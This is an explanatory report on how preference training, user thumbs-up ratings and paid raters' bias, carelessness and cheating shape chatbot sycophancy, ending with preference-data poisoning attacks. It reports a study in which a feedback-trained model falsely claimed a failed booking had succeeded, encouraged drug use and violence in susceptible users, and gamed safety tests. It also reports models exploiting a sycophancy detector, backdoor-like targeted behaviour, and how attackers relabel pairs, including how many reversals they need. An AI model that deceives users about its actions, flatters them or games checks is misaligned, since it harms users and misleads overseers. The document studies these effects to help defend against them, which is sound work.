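### Why a majority for agreement may not produce a positive gap

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap need not be positive even when most raters prefer agreement, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Raters may choose the agreeing reply by a modest margin in most comparisons but reject it overwhelmingly in a few, and those few can outweigh the rest.

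Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are mild, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something plainly dangerous, and raters prefer each of those only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing reply in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are negative. A mild reply has log-odds of +0.405 and a dangerous one −4.595, so the average is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.095.

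This offers developers little reassurance, because the gap determines the direction only under weak optimisation. In this example, agreement falls slightly while s stays below about 0.1. Beyond that, the increase in mild agreement outweighs the decrease in dangerous agreement. By s = 2, a model that began by agreeing 30% of the time agrees about 46% of the time, almost always mildly. Raters have taught it to avoid reckless endorsements, but it has become more sycophantic in every other case.

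Optimisation can also reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which agreeing replies score higher on average but a few corrections have exceptionally high scores. Weak optimisation increases agreement, but strong optimisation reduces it because it increasingly favours those few corrections. Anyone auditing a reward model therefore needs the spread of scores for agreeing and corrective replies as well as the averages.

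### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to find out how common positive gaps are. They used factual questions in which the user pressures the assistant. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for instance by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

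For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user made a suggestion, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. On most prompts, the accurate responses scored higher, so optimising a model for these scores should make it less sycophantic on those prompts.

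Shapira and colleagues checked this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Meta's engineers used the same procedure, with four candidates, when they trained on hearts. The amplification can be large. In the worked example, 30% of the model's replies agree with the user, and an agreeing reply always outscores a correction. An agreeing reply is therefore selected whenever at least one of the four candidates agrees, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time. A 51% preference among raters would have the same effect, because selection uses only the order of the scores. In practice, the scores of agreeing replies and corrections overlap, which weakens the effect.

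In the test, agreement rose with N on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The researchers had measured the gaps on responses from a different language model, so the prediction carried over to new text. But the same reward model both defined the gap and selected the responses, which made the prediction likely to succeed. The researchers also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This result fits the theory but comes from a single pair of models.

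The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the theorems. Responses written under an instruction to be supportive may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in content, and the reward models may have rewarded the tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct. In one published example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

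### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Raters might favour agreement for two reasons. They may find a supportive reply kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the belief themselves and so think the agreeing reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues point out that the second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They conjecture, but did not test, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people.

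Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fit the description because the user who asks the question also judges the reply. The effect could be large. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing reply 80% of the time and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If one in five independent raters holds the belief, the agreeing reply wins 40% of comparisons and the gap is −0.405. If the only raters are the people who asked, and they all hold the belief, it wins 80% and the gap is +1.386. Training would push the model away from agreeing in the first case and toward it in the second.

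Existing data give the conjecture mixed support. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own questions, preferred agreement with refuted moral and interpersonal claims far more strongly than raters in the other two datasets. Across all claims, valid or not, the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But with all levels of stakes combined, the preference was larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions to raters, any of which could explain the contrast.

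Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite, if anything. People who discussed their own conflict rated the approving chatbot 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, while people who imagined being in somebody else's dispute rated it 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. However, the replies differed between these experiments, and participants who were told to put themselves in the poster's place are hardly independent raters. A direct test would have the person who wrote a prompt and a stranger choose between the same two replies.

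### A penalty for agreement

A developer who knows that the reward favours agreement can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the trained model that would stop it from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. They measured the size of the change by KL divergence and proved that there is exactly one solution. The developer can reach it by training on a corrected score:

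corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

On prompts with a false belief, A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. If ordinary training would not have increased agreement, λ is zero. Otherwise it is ln(M₁/M₀)/s. In the worked example, λ is 0.405, the size of the gap, and the model goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the developer can use a single value for all prompts that holds average agreement steady.

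The penalty does not reduce sycophancy already present in the starting model. It also requires a way to detect, during training, when a response endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small purpose-built model, or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. All of these will be less reliable when a response endorses a belief only by implication or by leaving out the facts against it.

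Good detectors exist for evaluation. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. In training, though, the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, because a response that flatters the user without triggering the penalty keeps its full reward. In the worked example at s = 5, if the detector recognises only half of the agreeing replies, the model agrees about 65% of the time and the detector misses 88% of those replies. Anyone relying on the detector would therefore think the penalty had nearly solved the problem.

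Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. How much useful behaviour a model would lose along with the agreement is still unknown.

### How much preference training adds in practice

The theory explains how training on preferences can increase sycophancy, but not how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from this stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In three tests, they measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and spared the user's feelings when giving personal advice.

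Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and much of it came from supervised fine-tuning. On the personal advice test, for instance, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during fine-tuning and was 73.7% after preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

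These results contradict the common claim that human approval is the main source of sycophancy, at least for these models. They are still consistent with the theorem, because if the reward gap is positive on some prompts and negative on others, preference training should raise some scores and lower others, as it did here. The raters' tilt was also present. In all three models' data, the preferred responses showed more of the internal pattern that Yang and colleagues associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones did.

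Human approval may also have influenced the open models earlier, through their fine-tuning examples. Larger commercial models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of these examples. OpenAI found a similar loop behind the goblins. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the commercial models' training methods are secret. All three open models also learned from pairs of responses, so the study does not show what happens when a developer adds a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

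A reward that favours agreement can arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write scoring guides for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony had the judge reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with guides that emphasised a quality and others with guides that favoured its opposite.

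After ten steps of training, the two groups differed in undeserved agreement by 0.34 percentage points. The difference grew to 1.07 points at step 250 and 2.95 at step 1,000, a steady amplification consistent with the theory. The researchers had picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause the problem, while 20 qualities chosen at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant instruction can have the same effect as biased raters, but not how often this happens.

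Memory can have a larger effect without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a paragraph about the user directly before the question, undeserved agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The GPT-4o update changed both memory and the use of ratings, so an investigator would want to test the model with memory switched off before attributing the problem to the ratings.

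### Training directly on users' approval

The covariance theorem applies to any trait, including how often a chatbot says goodbye. When Meta fed ratings from real users directly into a chatbot's training, goodbyes became more common because they had received more hearts than other messages. Even with a weight of only 0.1 on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, to 2.0%. At a weight of 0.3, it reached 2.8%.

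The lighter weight increased hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, compared with 16% for the heavier weight. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes at the lighter weight. But both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, again because people tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both.

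The most visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an agreeable reply can also do harm. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot became more sycophantic in the stricter sense of endorsing false beliefs or bad decisions more often, so their results are evidence only that training on approval makes a model warmer.

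Han and colleagues also describe a difficulty that any developer in this position will face. Researchers who design a reward know what it is for and can look for how it might go wrong. Here, users defined the reward through their clicks, and the team had to read examples and run a sentiment classifier to work out afterwards what it had rewarded. They suggest counting the predicted hearts only when a reply is also helpful, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle, though they left this for later work.

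### Harm aimed at a few users

Averages over all users can hide much worse results for some of them. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They used KTO, the method that learns from single ratings, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

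The model had been through safety training and was mostly harmless at first, but its behaviour changed within a few cycles. In one scenario, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, where users said they wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage drug use and violence.

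Some users probably would not reward such replies, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Background notes implied that one group was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only this group rewarded harmful encouragement. The notes suggested that the others were independent, and they gave sensible ratings. Even when the susceptible group made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and give them harmful encouragement, while it behaved properly with everyone else.

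The theorem helps to explain why this happened even though 98% of users disapproved. The reward gap is specific to each prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the model can see about the user. If the notes reveal which group a user belongs to, each group has its own gap, since the users who disapproved were rating different conversations from the rest. Training can then push behaviour in opposite directions for the two groups.

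Attempts to repair the model had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but raised the model's scores on safety tests, making it look more trustworthy than it was. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better but sometimes left subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration.

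All of this took place in simulation, where Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward harm and had the background notes written so that the model could tell them apart. Their results show what training does with such ratings, but not how many real users give them. Real conversations may contain weaker clues, although a chatbot with memory has more information to use. Williams and colleagues call one of their own scenarios unrealistic, but their argument assumes only that a small minority of users will sometimes reward replies that harm them, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments make easy to believe.

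Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only in response to a particular cue. In this case there was no attacker. The simulated users rated each reply honestly, and the cue was a description of the users who liked the harmful replies. A saboteur who posed as a dependent user and rewarded the same replies would have produced the same training data, so an investigator cannot conclude that someone attacked a model just because it misbehaves with one narrow group.

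## Bias, carelessness and cheating among paid raters

A developer can choose what paid raters see, tell them what to reward and give the same item to several people, which seems to avoid the main weaknesses of user feedback. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports on internal documents that show OpenAI contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were a person. But people who rate for money may hurry or take shortcuts, and some invent their answers.

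### How paid comparisons are produced

AI developers usually buy this work from vendors such as Mercor or Scale AI, which owns the platforms Outlier and Remotasks. According to an estimate in The Nation (2025), Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document obtained by Cox (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026).

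On Project Lily, a worker picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt. The username is removed, but the prompt sometimes comes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The worker summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. An instruction guide seen by Cox calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Work on Outlier is similar. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who reviews anonymised chats in 30-minute blocks and scores the replies against a rubric, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour.

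Many workers say they have too little time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Vendors often give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who received one felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey also found that 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union published the survey and has an interest in the result, but complaints about time are not new. In 2023, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Bloomberg found that contractors rating Google's Bard chatbot had deadlines as short as three minutes. In the Bloomberg report, which Fortune (2023) republished, one contractor said an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this.

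Vendors check the work by planting questions with obvious answers, comparing raters with one another, and paying some contractors to review others' output. Comparing raters is an imprecise check because honest people often disagree. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset discussed earlier, researchers and crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time. A vendor that dismissed everyone who disagreed with a colleague would lose many careful workers.

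### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The effect of bad ratings on a model depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose honest raters prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, which gives A a Bradley-Terry score 0.405 higher than B's. If a fifth of the ratings come from people clicking at random, A's share falls to 58% and its lead to 0.323. The random votes for A and B cancel out, so the model learns a weaker version of the same preference.

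Suppose honest raters are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, and a fifth of the workforce saves time by always choosing the longer. The long answer wins 60% of comparisons and gains a lead of 0.405, entirely because of the shortcut. Hiring more people from the same workforce won't remove this lead, because a fifth of them will use the same shortcut.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general formula for this kind of shift:

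recorded preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the probability of preferring a response under normal conditions, f is the share of ratings that some condition affects, and δ is how far the condition moves the probability. If a condition affects 20% of ratings and moves the probability by 15 percentage points for those ratings, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The score difference is only 0.12, but at the optimisation strength of s = 10 used in the previous section, it multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 3.3.

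Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If raters at one vendor tend to lean the same way, each additional rater contributes less new information. For groups of equal size, the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number of raters, n the number in each group, and ρ the correlation between raters in the same group. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 48. With 1,000 independent raters, a 53% majority would be nearly two standard errors away from an even split. With 48, it would be less than half a standard error away and could easily be chance. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it among the people who rate AI responses.

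Checking raters against one another will not reveal an error that most of them share, because those raters will agree. The check will instead flag any rater who doesn't make the error.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters can also contradict their own earlier judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in two existing datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers found pairs of similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some of the PluriHarms differences may be justified, because one prompt in a pair was sometimes more harmful than the other. When the two prompts meant the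 same thing, the scores still differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion to report, as with the greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, which varied with what they had in mind. For example, one person rated the same neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

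In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average, so these contradictions do not largely cancel out as random errors would. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inattention does not fully explain the contradictions, because people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves. The researchers could not use demographic, ideological or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent.

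A developer's choice of which raters to keep can therefore change what a model learns to treat as harmful. But the experiment cannot show which verdicts are right. The link between consistency and strictness may also be partly arithmetical, since a person who gives almost every prompt a 95 will look both strict and consistent. The PluriHarms contradictions came from only seven pairs of similar prompts. Choosing between two responses may also be easier than rating one on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

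### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people from the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained about half of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants failed to notice 182 of the 200 switches (91%), an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

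The result doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are meaningless. In about a third of the switched trials, the explanation matched the response the person had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered it but did not object. In about a fifth, people justified the substitute, and in most of the rest they wrote something too vague to match either response. The page also hid the other response, whereas professional rating tools often show both.

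The finding matters most for quality control. People wrote as much, and took as long, when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining their real ones, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is correct. Raters would probably also miss many software faults that reversed their answers. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

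Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing the labels on between 0 and 50% of its 160,800 comparisons. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses for the model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved it for the model with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model puts in the right order, changed little. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 with 30% reversed.

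Suppose 90% of raters prefer response A to response B, and someone reverses three in every sixteen labels at random. A's recorded share drops to 75%, which halves its lead in log-odds from 2.2 to 1.1. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, and A still is, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the change.

The damage carries over to the responses a model gives. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. When half the labels had been reversed, the picks were no better than responses chosen at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more candidates.

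These thresholds are fairly reassuring about careless clicking. A person who chooses at random reverses only about half of the labels they would otherwise have given, so between a third and two thirds of the ratings would have to be random to halve the signal. But HH-RLHF was already noisy, and reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Tired or hurried raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. Commercial reward models are much larger than the two in this experiment and may tolerate more errors.

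### Working conditions and instructions

Raters under the same strain might make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work for long periods under stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, come to prefer responses that comfort and validate immediately and leave practical advice until later. The strain could come from the comparisons themselves, when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or from moderation work the raters also do for the same vendor. Their ratings would then shift in the same direction even though each rater was judging sincerely.

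This hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but nobody has yet demonstrated the effect. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will favor unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content, and that affected models will be unusually validating when users are in distress but not when they ask neutral questions. A model that was equally warm on every subject would count against the hypothesis.

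Testing the first prediction requires private records of what each rater had seen. Outsiders can test the second on public models, but a positive result would be ambiguous, because a company may deliberately make its chatbot comforting when users are upset.

Instructions are a better-documented source of shared judgments, since they are meant to influence everyone's ratings. When OpenAI tells contractors to mark down sycophancy, it is using paid ratings to counter a bias it found in user feedback. But a misjudged instruction influences ratings just as efficiently. If a guide put too much weight on warmth, careful raters would follow it more closely than careless ones, and reviewers would correct anyone who didn't, so quality checks would strengthen the bias. An investigator who saw only the ratings might attribute the bias to the raters' tastes rather than their employer's policy.

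Rules about which tasks raters must accept can also bias their ratings. Android Authority described a December 2024 TechCrunch report on GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's Gemini. The company had told raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, but then stopped allowing this. A rater who can't check a proof can still see that one answer is longer, better organised or more confident. If many raters fall back on these cues, their errors will not cancel out, even though none of them is cheating.

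### Spam in a Google project

Cheating for pay is the third possible cause of a bad model, alongside honest bias and manipulation. The most detailed public case involves Scale AI. In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale program that helped train Google's chatbot, then called Bard. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents defined spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

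Scale was supposed to staff the program with experts, but a former queue manager told Inc. that nobody verified people's degrees and that there were too few staff to track down the spammers. Another team once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's group. Many were paid for worthless work, and some who had been banned came back through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a computer's location. Supervisors were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect machine-written text. Managers also tried excluding workers from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have removed honest workers too.

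Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. Inc. did not establish that the bad work had reached Google's models. It wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether it had affected Google's data, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025).

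Business Insider separately found lists in which Scale had marked contractors for "cheating". According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the lists were among 85 documents about projects for Google, Meta and xAI that anyone with the link could open. They support both Scale's claim that it looked for cheats and Inc.'s claim that some raters cheated, but they don't show how many cheats Scale missed. Outsiders could also edit some of the documents. If those included a project's instructions, an outsider could have biased honest raters' work by changing them.

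Much of the spam that Inc. described was text, which a supervisor can read. Bad comparisons are harder to spot, because a random choice between two responses looks like a considered one.

### Rented accounts and AI-written work

Vendors identify raters by their accounts, but people trade these accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes this trade. Outlier pays more in Europe and North America than in Kenya or India, so a person in a rich country passes the identity check and someone elsewhere does the work. A residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through an ordinary home address, makes the worker appear to be in the right country. The two split the pay. One Kenyan worker said the Canadian owner of his account gave him half.

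Reporters posing as participants found a WhatsApp group for such accounts with about 1,000 members. One member claimed to obtain ten verified accounts a day, though sellers have reason to exaggerate. Another took $100 from a reporter and never handed over an account. An organiser who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and deactivates accounts when necessary, but it didn't directly say whether the people who sign up are the people who do the work. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which summarises a Business Insider report, counts at least 100 Facebook groups that offered training accounts, about 40 of which had been removed.

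Ratings from a rented account are not necessarily bad. The Kenyan worker said he had experience in mathematics and chemistry, and he may have been better qualified than the account's owner. But the trade makes account records unreliable as evidence. Forty accounts under one organiser look like the fake accounts a manipulator might use, even if forty competent people are using them to earn money. Someone who did want to influence a model could also use this market to buy access that has already passed the identity check.

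Other workers use their own accounts but have a chatbot do the work. In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had fired several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which gives no usable rate and leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes workers immediately once it confirms they have done so.

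Detecting chatbot use depends largely on reviewers' suspicions. Scale's supervisors had used an automated detector, but a document from the OpenAI projects forbids such tools because "they are not reliable". Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and they must not tell a worker what made them suspicious. This method can catch a pasted critique, but reviewers may also accuse people who happen to write that way. It helps little when a worker asks a chatbot which response is better and submits only the choice.

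Raters who consult the same chatbot are no longer independent. Fifty accounts may then reflect the preferences of one model, including the tendency to favour style over corrected errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute to AI judges. The chatbot may also repeat the worker's own opinion. When Wu told AI judges that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model changed its verdict about 91% of the time. A worker who mentions a favourite when asking the chatbot to choose will probably have that choice confirmed, and the vendor will record it as a considered judgment.

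### What cheating does to a model

The effect of cheating depends on the worker's shortcut. Random clicking weakens the signal from other raters. Always choosing the first response has much the same effect if the vendor shuffles the order. Choosing the longer response, or the one a chatbot recommends, biases the data toward length or the chatbot's choices, and the bias grows if many workers use the same shortcut.

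Even random labeling errors may bias a model toward longer responses. Wu found a weak correlation of 0.16 between a response's length and its score in the model trained on clean HH-RLHF labels, which rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. With half of them reversed, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the model still tended to rank longer responses higher. A developer whose chatbot has become long-winded therefore can't assume that any rater preferred long answers.

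Cheating is a less plausible explanation for a change as specific as GPT-4o's flattery. Random clicks do not favor flattery, and the new signal that OpenAI described came from ChatGPT's users, who were not paid. Poor work by paid raters may have weakened OpenAI's other reward signals and so given the users' preference for flattery more influence, but OpenAI did not report the quality of that work in its posts.

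One contractor interviewed by Cox did not fit into any of these categories. This person, who had trained models for several AI companies, either did not concentrate and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. Choosing at random is cheating for pay, while deliberately picking the worst response is manipulated feedback. Sabotage does about twice as much damage, because a deliberate wrong choice always reverses the label and a random choice does so about half the time. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. If one person in 300 reverses every label and everyone does the same amount of work, a third of one per cent of the data is wrong, far below the levels that halved the signal in Wu's experiment. That calculation assumes that the false ratings are scattered at random across the dataset.

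## How false ratings can change a model

A saboteur who can choose the subject can do more damage with the same number of ratings than the contractor, whose false ratings were scattered over whatever comparisons the vendor assigned. If honest users hardly ever rate replies about a certain company or a certain kind of code, a few hundred false ratings may be most of the feedback the model is trained on for that subject.

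### What an attacker controls

A training example consists of a prompt, one or two responses and a label. Few attackers control all three.

| Attacker | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a preference dataset | Writes it | Writes it | Chooses it |
| Someone who can edit stored ratings | Can't change it | Can't change it | Can reverse any label |
| Paid rater | Receives it | Receives it | Chooses it |
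| Chatbot user or public voter | Writes it | Gets whatever the model writes | Chooses it |

Unlike paid raters, users can raise any subject they like, but they can only rate what the model wrote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons developers have had for thinking user feedback is fairly safe: many honest ratings dilute a malicious user's, preference training changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and users cannot write the training responses themselves. The paper's experiments cast doubt on all three, though less firmly than the headline results suggest.

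Some people want to damage AI training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed some action against AI. Only 4.6% of these concerned data poisoning, which means planting false or harmful training examples, though tools that alter images were counted separately. The poisoning tools the paper describes feed bad text and code to the programs that collect web pages for pretraining, and don't affect ratings. But the search relied largely on the names of known tools and missed most actions described without one, so it could easily have missed a plan to submit false ratings by hand.

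Raters who aren't hostile can also have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how a developer combines their judgments may gain by misstating them. When people with different tastes contribute to one reward model, its scores can behave like a Borda count, a voting system that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose a rater likes short answers best, medium ones second and long ones least. If medium answers are the main rival to short ones, the rater can help the short ones by falsely voting for long answers over medium ones, which is manipulated feedback.

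### Attackers who can write or relabel pairs

Researchers first studied the most powerful attackers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that wants a chatbot to praise its products and can slip examples into a public dataset. They had a language model rewrite good replies to mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a favourable or hostile tone. They then added pairs in which the rewritten reply was ranked above another, equal to between 1 and 5% of the original data.

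A reward model trained on the mixture preferred the rewritten replies to the original good ones 80 to 95% of the time on average. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem. The researchers used the reward model in three rounds of best-of-N selection to train an 11-billion-parameter model. By their standard, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases with a favourable tone, the finished model mentioned the name in at least 95% of its replies, whatever the question. Hostile mentions were harder to produce.

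This attacker had an advantage that a rater lacks. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put the rewritten replies into the supervised fine-tuning examples, so the model was already mentioning the name before any reward model scored it. This helped because a reward can strengthen only what a model sometimes produces. They estimate that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably fail unless the model already used the name in more than about 5% of its replies.

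*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compared 22 models. The researchers altered 3% of a preference dataset so that the model would mention a chosen name whenever a prompt ended with a certain common phrase. This raised the frequency of the name by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others. In a second attack, the researchers reversed labels in 5% of another dataset to degrade one quality at a time. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on the scale they used, but honesty never fell by more than 12.

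These experiments show that relabelling can work without explaining how many labels an attacker needs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked this out for DPO, the method that trains a model directly on pairs. Let q be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice. An honest pair pulls the model toward the preferred response with a strength proportional to β(1 − q), and the same pair with its label reversed pulls the other way with a strength proportional to βq. Reversing the label therefore changes the pull by

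β(1 − q) + βq = β

multiplied by a measure of how different the two responses are. The q has cancelled out, so the effect of each reversal is the same at every stage of training, and an attacker can calculate it in advance. The attacker then looks for the smallest set of reversals whose combined effect holds the model at the target they want.

If D is the strength with which the honest data would pull the model away from that target, the attacker needs at least

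D / 2β

reversals. (The 2 comes from a limit that Yang, Xu and Lai place on how different two responses can be.) D adds up over the whole dataset, so it grows with the number of honest comparisons that contradict what the attacker wants.

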